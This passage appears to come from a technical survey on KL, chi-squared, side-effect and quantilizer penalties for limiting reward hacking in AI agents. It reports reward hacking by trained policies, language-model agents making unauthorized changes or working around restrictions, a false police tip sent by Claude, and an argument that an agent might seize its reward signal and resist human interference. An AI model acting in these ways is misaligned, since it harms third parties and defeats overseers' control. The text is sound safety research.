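It is still unclear why a single, arbitrary auxiliary reward worked so well. Using four or eight gave worse results, the opposite of what happened in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty may also have helped the agents learn the task, which could explain the higher rewards. In the main comparison, they tested the agents on the levels used for training. The damage score compares the green cells with how they would have developed without the agent, so the experiment does not cover cases where doing nothing is harmful.

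### Where doing nothing is a poor standard

Removing every reason to undo past effects also removes the agent's reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. Suppose an agent leaves a house to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to criticize the stepwise baseline. The agent is penalized for the vase as soon as it opens the door, because the broken vase appears in the rollout. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is part of the default future, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty.

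They therefore return to the inaction baseline and suggest preventing harmful offsetting by rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays complete. Their method also replaces the penalty with a bonus for future tasks the agent could still complete, counting only those that would also have been possible if it had done nothing. They prove that in a deterministic environment, where each action has a single possible result, this bonus alone never gives the agent a reason to depart from the baseline. In a gridworld with three boxes and three coins, agents without the bonus caused three side effects per episode. A neural network approximation of the bonus reduced this to about one, while the exact version ran out of memory.

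Lindner and colleagues object to the ongoing reward. If it is large enough to prevent offsetting, it may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm that follows from the completed task. Many tasks have no point of completion, and an agent that keeps earning reward has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal model to identify the consequences of the goal. The agent could undo anything except those consequences, so it would close the door and keep the rescued vase off the belt. They had no such method for tasks without a definite goal state.

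Inaction can also be dangerous. A self-driving car that stops steering on a winding road will crash. If inaction is the baseline, the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the baseline must be a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues disagree, since they use the baseline only to filter out events that the agent did not cause. That works for the customer's sushi, but less well for a system already in control of a car, which would cause the crash by doing nothing.

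In a chaotic environment, almost every action eventually changes almost everything. Moving around a room may alter next month's weather, so a penalty on changes to the exact state of the world would discourage all movement. Designers could describe the world more coarsely, but the penalty would still count a large difference in the weather. Lindner and colleagues propose comparing probabilities instead of particular outcomes. Walking across a room may lead to different weather, but it hardly changes the probability of a storm.

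The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it is bad. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The controller could choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. The same penalty would discourage it from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. AUP can reflect such differences if its auxiliary goals do, but then designers have to specify what they value, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

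The range of useful values for λ can be narrow. In SafeLife, a weight five times the default made the agents more cautious, and still higher weights made them stop moving. Designers can start high and lower λ until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction may take the agent straight from idle to unsafe. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight while the agent operates and provides guarantees on how often violations occur. It also allows any scoring function in place of AUP's estimates of attainable reward, so the value of the guarantees depends on how well the chosen function defines a violation.

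### The same acts under a KL penalty

Suppose a software maintenance agent has a reference policy that deletes old log files, without keeping a copy, in 90% of episodes. The KL penalty is zero if the agent keeps deleting them at that rate, and only 0.1 nats if it deletes them every time. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline penalizes each deletion, because the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the lost files.

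The result is reversed if the agent writes a harmless status note in French, which the reference model does once in 10,000 episodes. Doing this in every episode adds 9.2 nats to the agent's divergence from the reference model, but it barely changes the agent's ability to reach states or achieve goals, since the agent can rewrite the note at any time.

The two penalties also differ when they are very strong. A large enough KL penalty makes the agent behave like the reference, which still answers questions and writes code, while a large enough side-effect penalty with an inaction baseline makes the agent do nothing. An agent that always did nothing would incur no side-effect penalty, but if the reference did nothing in only one episode out of a thousand, the agent's KL divergence from it would be 6.9 nats.

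A KL penalty avoids some of the faults of side-effect penalties. The divergence at each step can't be negative, so later actions can't cancel the penalty for earlier ones, and the agent gains nothing by putting the rescued vase back on the belt. A customer eating some sushi doesn't increase the penalty either, because the customer's choices don't enter the ratio of action probabilities. For driving, a policy trained on competent drivers is a far better default than letting go of the wheel. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that "following the road" would be a better baseline but was hard to define for tasks in general. A pretrained model provides such a default wherever it can act, though not necessarily a good one.

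The divergence penalty for leaving the door open depends on how often the reference does so. If the reference closes the door 95% of the time, an agent that always leaves it open adds 3 nats of divergence per outing. If the reference usually leaves it open, the agent can do the same with little or no penalty, whether or not there is a vase inside.

### Side effects of language model agents

Relative reachability and AUP are hard to apply directly to language model agents, which work with email, files and websites that nobody can simulate completely. Some researchers instead compare an agent's changes with the ones its user authorized. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the permitted changes, and a program checks every change the agent makes against that list. For instance, an agent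 told to reply to a customer about an outage may not comment on the related internal ticket.

Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, completed 89.2% of the tasks and made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included unauthorized changes, which a test of task success alone would have missed. The rate of unauthorized changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two models completed similar shares of the tasks.

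Much of the problem came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but in 38.8% of these runs they made a change without asking. On the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. The rate was about twice as high when the target belonged to a series or thread, or had related records in other tools, as when it stood alone. SABench measures whether an agent stayed within its permissions, and a trivial unauthorized comment counts the same as a damaging one.

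Actions that look routine can affect third parties. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to get at data. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia while it was making up and carrying out example tasks on random webpages. Anthropic considered the real-world impact of the cases it had found minimal. Filling in a form is ordinary behavior for a web agent, whether the form goes to a test page or to the police. The cases therefore illustrate how little the type of action reveals about its effects, though they are not evidence about the KL penalty.

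Several safeguards are meant to prevent such effects while an agent is running. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse, and Progent, which gives each tool call only the permissions it needs. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels are only advisory. Like relative reachability, POLAR and the destructive label single out actions that are hard to undo, but they don't require calculating which states remain reachable.

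### Which world serves as the default

The earlier limit on how far a given divergence can move the probability of a single event extends to the whole distribution of outcomes. Let P_π be the probabilities of the world's possible states at the end of an episode under the new policy, and P_ref the same probabilities under the reference. Each final state results from an episode, and ignoring how the episode got there can only reduce the divergence. Therefore

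KL(P_π ‖ P_ref) ≤ KL(episode).

The left-hand side is close to the measure that Lindner and colleagues proposed for chaotic environments. Their measure is a divergence between the probabilities of outcomes under the agent's actions and under a baseline's actions. If the baseline is the reference policy, a KL budget caps this measure without requiring a model of the environment.

Suppose developers use a model that makes unauthorized changes in 15.2% of its runs, the SABench average, as the reference for a new agent. With zero divergence, the new agent makes them just as often. With a budget of 0.02 nats per run, the rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 23%. That is a small change from having the reference do the work, but the rate would have been zero if no agent had acted. Eliminating the unauthorized changes would take only 0.16 nats of divergence, but the penalty gives the agent no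 reason to do so, and the proxy reward may not either.

The better default depends on the purpose. If people already rely on an agent's work, things could get worse if it suddenly did nothing, so the reference is the more sensible default. To measure how much harm comes from deploying the agent at all, we have to compare against a world without it. Penalties on how often a policy visits each state depend on results, as side-effect penalties do, but they usually keep the reference as their default.

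Krakovna et al. (2020) point out that a quantilizer does not consistently remove the incentive for side effects, because it still sometimes samples harmful actions. A side-effect penalty can remove that incentive, but only for effects that its deviation measure detects.

| | KL penalty | Quantilizer | Side-effect penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | What the reference policy would do in each situation | The reference's distribution of actions or whole plans | A baseline state, usually the result of doing nothing |
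| What it charges for or limits | The average log of how much more likely the agent's outputs have become | The factor by which any action can become more likely, at most 1/q | Changes in which states or goals the agent can still reach |
| Knowledge needed | Output probabilities under both policies, and a value for β | Samples from the reference, their ranking by proxy reward, and a value for q | A model of the environment or learned estimates of what remains possible, a definition of inaction, and a value for λ |
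| Guarantee | The divergence over an episode limits how far the probability of any outcome can move, but only weakly for rare disasters | For a single choice, expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the reference's | No general limit on harm; some versions provably give no incentive to interfere in deterministic environments |
| Typical failure | A reward hack that the reference already produces, or that earns enough to outweigh the penalty | Harmful actions that rank highest, or mild steps that add up to an extreme plan | Doing nothing, offsetting or interference, depending on the baseline and λ |

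## Extreme reward errors and the choice of divergence

How often reward errors outweigh the KL penalty depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of an error above x shrinks at least as fast as some decaying exponential as x grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, it shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential.

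Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward error is heavy-tailed. They treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with almost no more true reward than the reference policy. "Catastrophic" here means losing all the intended gains from optimization, which leaves a policy about as useful as the reference and not necessarily worse.

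### How rare rewards escape the penalty

The proof builds such a policy directly. Choose a large reward t and a constant c, and let F(t) be the probability that a reply from the reference earns more than t. Now raise the total probability of those replies to c/t and shrink all the others in proportion. The raised replies each earn more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average reward. The divergence is roughly

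(c/t) · log((c/t) / F(t)).

As t grows, c/t shrinks toward zero. The logarithm grows because replies with such high rewards are rarer, but under a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t, so their product goes to zero however large c is.

The table shows the divergence for c = 10 with a heavy tail, F(t) = 1/t³, and with an exponential tail, F(t) = e⁻ᵗ, which counts as light.

| Reward t | New probability of exceeding t | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the light tail |
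|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the light tail, moving to more extreme replies does not reduce the divergence needed for a given gain in average reward. With the heavy tail, the policy gains at least 10 points of average reward with almost no divergence. Its true reward barely changes, because a tiny divergence can change the average of a light-tailed quantity only slightly. Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models that write one token at a time, since each token is added to the existing text and the reward depends only on the finished text.

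The formula for the optimal policy also fails when rewards are heavy-tailed, because the sum Z is then infinite for every β. The penalized objective can grow without limit, so no policy is optimal.

If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty always increases the true reward. The factor exp(r/β) splits into one part for the true reward and one for the error, and because the two are independent, the error's part doesn't change the distribution of true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that the increase in true reward has no limit if the true reward is unbounded. If the true reward and the error are both normally distributed with the same variance, half of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward.

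Heavy-tailed reward errors also cause problems for methods other than a KL penalty. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random among all replies whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed, independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail than the true reward, then raising the threshold far enough returns the average true reward to the reference model's level, because very high scores almost always come from one enormous error. The quantilizer's limit on expected harm still holds for any fixed q, but making q smaller eventually yields no gain in true reward over the reference model.

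### The tails of real reward models

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous.

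Random samples rarely include the most extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring text by changing tokens to raise Starling's score. The best text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's own writing. But the Llama model would produce that text with a probability of only about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that wrote it in 1% of its replies would diverge from the Llama model by 13.4 nats and raise its average reward by about 0.02. With the same divergence, it could raise its average reward far more by favoring the highest-scoring of its ordinary replies.

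This is fairly good evidence that these two models do not have heavy tails where it matters, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. The scores also combine true reward and error, so a light tail in the scores suggests, but does not prove, a light tail in the error.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Light-tailed, independent error would never make the true reward fall, yet Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall under strong optimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true reward are related, because the features that earn a reply an undeservedly high score also tend to make it worse. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might have heavier tails than the open ones.

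Selecting replies by a reward model's score can fail to improve them even if the model's errors average zero at every level of quality. In one example, the true reward is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad replies, but its error on middling ones has a variance of 4. Nearly all the highest scores then go to middling replies whose errors happen to be large and positive, so selecting for ever higher scores brings the average true reward back to 0.

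The theorem also shows only that bad policies with low divergence exist, and training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, which could still raise the true reward. They worry more about a fixed KL budget, because a policy that already hacks its reward can get more reward by making the hacks more extreme, and it can free up the necessary divergence by giving up improvements in quality.

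A bounded reward cannot have heavy tails, so the result does not apply to most verifiable rewards, such as whether a program passes a test. But clipping a reward can create a new error. If a trading agent's recorded profits and losses are capped, the agent has no more reason to avoid a loss far beyond the cap than a loss at the cap.

### One rare disaster under four limits

A KL penalty protects poorly against rare disasters even when the reward is bounded. Suppose the reference model does something catastrophic in one episode per million, so p = 0.000001. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes no episode more than 100 times as likely, so the probability of catastrophe is at most 100p, or 0.0001.

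Consider now the limits that other measures would set for a policy that diverges as much as this quantilizer does. Every episode in its top 1% is 100 times as likely as before, so its KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. Chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[π/π_ref] − 1.

For the quantilizer this is 100 − 1 = 99. Let x be the probability of the catastrophe under some other policy. By the earlier limit on single events, raising x to 0.38 takes at least 0.38 · log(380,000) + 0.62 · log(0.62), or 4.88 − 0.30 = 4.58 nats. A KL budget of 4.6 nats therefore allows a catastrophe in about 38% of episodes. With a chi-squared budget of 99, the corresponding condition is

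(x − p)² / (p · (1 − p)) ≤ 99,

so x can be at most about √(99p), which is 0.01.

A fourth measure, total variation distance, is the largest amount by which the probability of any event changes. The quantilizer's distance from the reference is 0.99, because it always picks from a set of episodes that has a total probability of 1% under the reference. A limit of 0.99 on total variation distance would therefore allow a policy to cause the catastrophe 99% of the time.

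| Measure | Value for the quantilizer | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million disaster | Highest probability of a one-in-a-billion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Largest probability ratio | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |

If a disaster is a thousand times rarer under the reference model, the limit on its probability under the optimized model is a thousand times lower when the largest probability ratio is bounded, about 32 times lower when chi-squared is bounded, and only a third lower when KL is bounded. A safer reference therefore reduces the worst-case risk only slightly under a KL budget of this size, and not at all under a total variation budget.

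*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that total variation has another defect. A policy that earns as much reward as a total-variation limit allows makes only the actions with the highest expected reward more likely. Moving a percentage point of probability uses up the same amount of the limit wherever it goes, so the policy takes probability from the worst actions and gives it all to the best.

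In the earlier example with three replies, optimizing under a total-variation limit of 0.3 would raise the probability of the confident nonsense from 1% to 31% and lower that of the short answer from 70% to 40%. The detailed answer the designers want would stay at 29%. Even a perfectly trustworthy reference doesn't prevent this kind of shift. Cohen and colleagues consider KL divergence safer because it at least rules out anything the reference would never do.

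### A bound based on correlation

Chi-squared divergence also allows a proof about the true reward itself. Designers usually choose a proxy because it goes along with what they want in the situations they have in mind. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines a reasonable proxy as one that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two can differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

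One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars merge onto a highway among human drivers. The true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Under normal driving, commutes get shorter as average speed rises. A policy trained on speed alone learned to stop a car on the on-ramp forever, which kept highway traffic fast but left everyone behind that car stuck.

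This definition is narrower than the usual one. A policy that first improves and then loses half of its improvement is not hacking by this standard, because it still beats the reference. In exchange, the threshold is clear, and it leads to a guarantee. Let P be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference and T its gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the reference. Then

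T ≥ (P − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

To derive the bound, we standardize both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, then subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The difference has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So P − rT is at most √(1 − r²) · √χ², and rearranging gives the bound.

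The same inequality shows that if a heavy-tailed proxy reward has finite variance, a policy with almost no chi-squared divergence can gain almost no proxy reward. The policy in the first row of the heavy-tail table has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. The inequality gives no protection when the variance is infinite. With F(t) = 1/t^1.5, for instance, the chi-squared divergence of the same construction also shrinks to zero.

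If the correlation is 0.8, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations has a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375, standard deviations. The bound soon stops being useful as optimization gets stronger. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a proxy gain of 2.67 standard deviations, but the penalty term is 0.6 · √99, or 5.97. The bound therefore allows a true loss of 4.1 standard deviations, and it is positive only if the correlation is above 0.96.

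Laidlaw and colleagues also show that in some environments the bound can never rise above zero, even though better policies exist. The reference policy always scores zero, so a system that maximizes the bound exactly will at worst match that policy's performance.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call the worst-case guarantee of this approach weak and derive a tighter one:

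T ≥ r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²).

In the example with a proxy gain of 0.9, it guarantees 0.46 instead of 0.375. The formula comes from finding the worst true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and the method trains the policy against that reward. The training aims to improve worst-case reward, and in five environments the resulting policies did better on this measure than those from the earlier method. Liu and colleagues also report higher average rewards and less variation across a wide range of correlations.

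### Penalizing where a policy goes

The chi-squared divergence in these bounds compares the two policies' occupancy measures over state-action pairs. Standard training instead compares the actions the two policies choose in the same state. The difference matters because small changes in behavior can lead to very different states.

Suppose a robot in a safe room has a 1% chance per step of leaving through a one-way door under the reference policy and a 2% chance under the new policy. The KL divergence between the two policies is only 0.004 nats per step. After 100 steps, the chance that the robot has left is 63% under the reference policy and 87% under the new one.

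Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on action choices cannot guarantee an improvement in general. For almost any standard divergence, and any way of scaling it, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalized objective while its true reward falls. Their construction works much like the door example. The policy is penalized only while it is in the room, but a faulty proxy can reward it at every step outside, so in a long episode the reward outweighs the penalty. A hard budget on the total divergence over the episode would still limit the chance of leaving, since leaving takes about 0.17 nats over 100 steps in this example.

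They tested both kinds of penalty in five environments, including the traffic simulation. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy reward ignores political costs. In a diabetes simulator, the policy doses insulin, and the proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin. In the chatbot environment, a model with 1.4 billion parameters is trained against a small reward model, while a much larger one stands in for the true reward. In a gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered.

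The occupancy penalty depends on how much more often the new policy visits each state. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two policies' visits apart, and its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between their visit frequencies. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and diabetes scores are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
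|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as on actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions | 9.17 |
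| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse. In the diabetes simulator, however, action penalties did not improve on the reference, while occupancy penalties achieved most of the possible improvement. A slightly lower dose of insulin at each step is a small change in action, but it can push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

In every environment except the tomato gridworld, either switching from actions to occupancy mattered more than switching from KL to chi-squared, or neither switch made much difference. For the chatbot, the gain from chi-squared was smaller than the variation between KL runs. In the pandemic environment, even the best penalty in the table achieved only about a tenth of the possible improvement, which shows how much a penalty can limit improvement.

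Two details weaken the evidence. The researchers picked the best penalty strength to report for each method using the true reward, which developers would not have. They also clipped the discriminator's effect on the reward to keep training stable, but the theorem relies on penalizing extreme ratios in full, so its guarantee does not apply exactly to the trained policies.

For a chatbot that writes one reply to one prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that use tools over many turns, but whether they do depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, the occupancy version of KL is again a sum of divergences between action choices. Comparing occupancy adds something only if developers describe states more coarsely, for example by what a database contains. Developers then have to decide which features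 to include in the description.

### Chi-squared in preference training

Chi-squared divergence is easier to use when a model trains on a fixed set of human preferences. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular direct alignment algorithm. DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. The modified method, χPO, adds the ratio itself to this logarithm, which amounts to penalizing both chi-squared and KL divergence. The main change takes one line of code.

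If rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can make a rare reply up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as it is under the pretrained model. Under the combined penalty, the factor is at most roughly 1 + R/β. For R/β = 10, the limit is about 22,000 with the KL penalty and about 11 with the combined penalty.

Huang and colleagues justify choosing chi-squared divergence by showing that it limits reward errors. If a reward model learns from the reference's replies, its average error on another policy's replies grows at most in proportion to √(1 + χ²), where χ² is that policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. The divergence therefore indicates how far to trust the reward model, and no similar result holds for KL. They also prove that, given enough data, χPO can match any policy whose replies the reference produces often enough. The amount of data DPO needs depends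 instead on the policy that the reference covers worst, among all those the model could represent.

They illustrate this with a reference model that half the time gives a dependable reply worth 0.5. It also has two very rare replies, one worth 1 and one worth 0, and all its other replies are worth 0. Suppose the data contain 1,000 comparisons, each rare reply has a probability of 1 in 2,000, and neither appears. Training may then confuse the two. If it does, at β = 0.03 a policy with a KL penalty would choose the worthless rare reply more than 99.9% of the time. A policy with the combined penalty would choose it less than 1% of the time and the dependable reply about 99% of the time. Tuning β improves the KL-penalized policy, but even at the best setting, near 0.15, it chooses the dependable reply only about 94% of the time.

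Huang and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, the methods performed about equally. χPO did better when the penalty was too weak or training went on too long, though its win rate also fell after four epochs at β = 0.05. Developers rarely know the right setting in advance, so a method that does better at poor settings is useful even if its best result is no higher.

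### What a stricter limit costs

The improvement lost by using a stricter measure depends on how common good replies are under the reference. If rewards under the reference are normally distributed, a KL budget of 4.6 nats allows a gain of up to √(2 · 4.6), or 3.03 standard deviations. A chi-squared budget of 99 allows 2.75, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 gains 2.67. Moving from KL to the quantilizer reduces the possible gain by about 12%, while the upper limit on the probability of the one-in-a-million disaster falls from 0.38 to 0.0001.

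Strict measures have an even larger advantage if developers first decide how much risk they will accept. Keeping the probability of the same disaster below 0.0001 requires a KL budget of about 0.00036 nats, which allows a gain of 0.03 standard deviations, or a chi-squared budget of about 0.0098, which allows a gain of 0.1 standard deviations. The quantilizer gains 2.67 standard deviations within the same risk limit.

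The limits reduce performance much more when the best reply is extremely rare. All four depend only on probabilities, so they apply equally to a one-in-a-million disaster and a one-in-a-million breakthrough. With the budgets in the table, a KL limit lets a policy produce the breakthrough in up to 38% of episodes, a chi-squared limit in 1%, and the quantilizer in 0.01%. To get such a reply more often, a developer needs a looser limit, a better reference, or some way of checking that the rare reply is good.

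## When the reference is only an imitation of a trusted person

People may have good reason to trust a particular doctor or engineer, but nobody knows the exact probability that this person would take a given action. Developers instead train a model to predict the person's actions from examples, and then penalize a new policy for diverging from that model. The limits on harm in the previous sections are therefore relative to the model, not the person. If the model gives some probability to an action that the person would never take, the new policy can take that action at a finite penalty.

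### Close to the model, far from the person

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin. Suppose a trusted person always places the coin tails up, and a model of this person gives heads a 1% probability. The person's divergence from the model is only 0.01 nats, so the model is a very good imitation. If a new policy copies the model exactly, its divergence from the model is zero, but its divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes places the coin heads up and the person never does.

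An AI can be close in KL divergence to an imitator that is itself close to the trusted person, yet still be far from the person. Training the imitator minimizes forward KL, which hardly penalizes it for giving a small probability to an action the person would never take. An optimizer with a reverse KL penalty for diverging from the imitator can then make that action common.

More examples help, but slowly. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of heads after n tails in a row is 1/(n + 2). A policy that always produces heads diverges from this prediction by 13.8 nats after a million examples and by 16.1 nats after ten million. This is the easy case, in which every new situation is the same as the old ones.

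### Why a new situation weakens the penalty

Cohen and colleagues prove that in new situations, extra data may not help at all. Their proof uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−n), where n is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Programs gain or lose weight according to how well they predict the data, and the predictor takes a weighted average of their forecasts. No real computer can run this procedure, but it is a standard model of careful and open-minded reasoning.

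Suppose this predictor has learned from a long record of a trusted person's actions, and then an event E happens for the first time. In one of the paper's examples, E is the event that the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House. The proof then has four steps.

1. Take any program that predicts the person. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on predicts that the person will do whatever earns the agent nearly the highest possible reward.
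2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the first.
3. E has never happened before, so the two programs have made identical predictions about all the data. However long the record is, it has not changed the ratio of their weights.
4. Every program has a partner of this kind, and together the partners hold at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the total weight. Once E happens, the predictor gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-maximizing policy gives it.

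The ratio between the two probabilities is then at most 2^Δ. Taking logarithms gives a limit on the divergence of the reward-maximizing policy, π*, from the predictor:

KL(π* ‖ predictor) ≤ Δ · log 2, where Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(v · ξ) + d.

The published theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit that is also true.

K is the length of the shortest program that does a job. K(E) is the length for a program that recognizes the event, so it is small for events with a simple description. K(U) is the length for a program that computes the agent's objective, and it is very small if the objective only adds up rewards. The third term is the length for a program that outputs a single number, the target reward v times the probability ξ that the predictor gave to the history so far. The second program uses this number to determine when its search for a good enough policy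 can stop. The constant d covers the remaining code, including a search procedure and Bayes' rule, and does not depend on the event or on how long the agent keeps acting.

Suppose the four terms add up to 300 bits. The limit is then 208 nats for the agent's whole remaining lifetime. An agent with an allowance of 0.01 nats per token would accumulate that much in only 20,800 tokens. The agent can also save all 208 nats until E happens.

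The limit does not depend directly on the length of the training record. More data can help only by using up the simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that the passage of time keeps producing simple new events, such as the trillionth step of an agent's life, which takes very few words to describe.

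The theorem is worrying only if getting nearly maximal reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues think this is plausible for a very capable agent acting in the real world, because the surest way to keep its reward at the maximum may be to take control of the reward signal and stop people from interfering. The theorem shows that such a policy fits within the budget, but an optimizer would still have to find it. A tight enough budget for the agent's whole lifetime would exclude it, but developers would have little room to relax that budget as their data grew.

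It is less clear how much of this applies to neural networks. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that these networks generalize well because they approximate the preference for short programs. If so, a better imitator might be more prone to simple but inhuman behavior in new situations. Cohen and colleagues tested part of this idea on a real language model.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

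In the experiment, a policy wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model without further fine-tuning, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference for the teacher. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as reward. An episode ended after 256 tokens.

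The researchers first tried an ordinary penalty on each nat of KL divergence. Once the policy found a strategy with enough reward, the penalty hardly mattered, and a penalty large enough to prevent this also kept the policy from learning anything. So they built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget per episode, and trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat policies because it earned much less reward than the others.

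With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the classifier gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also removed the blank lines between turns, which left room for more turns and therefore more reward. With 10 nats, it used almost all of its budget to silence the conversation but only partly succeeded.

Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies. After those, the reference model predicted more empty replies, so continuing them added very little. When the researchers doubled the length of the episodes without changing the total budget, the average divergence per token halved. Yet empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. A low average divergence per token can therefore hide a complete change of behavior near the start of an episode.

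GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the policy named first.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat policy against the reference | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat policy against the reference | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat policy against the 10-nat policy | 17.7% | 14.3% |

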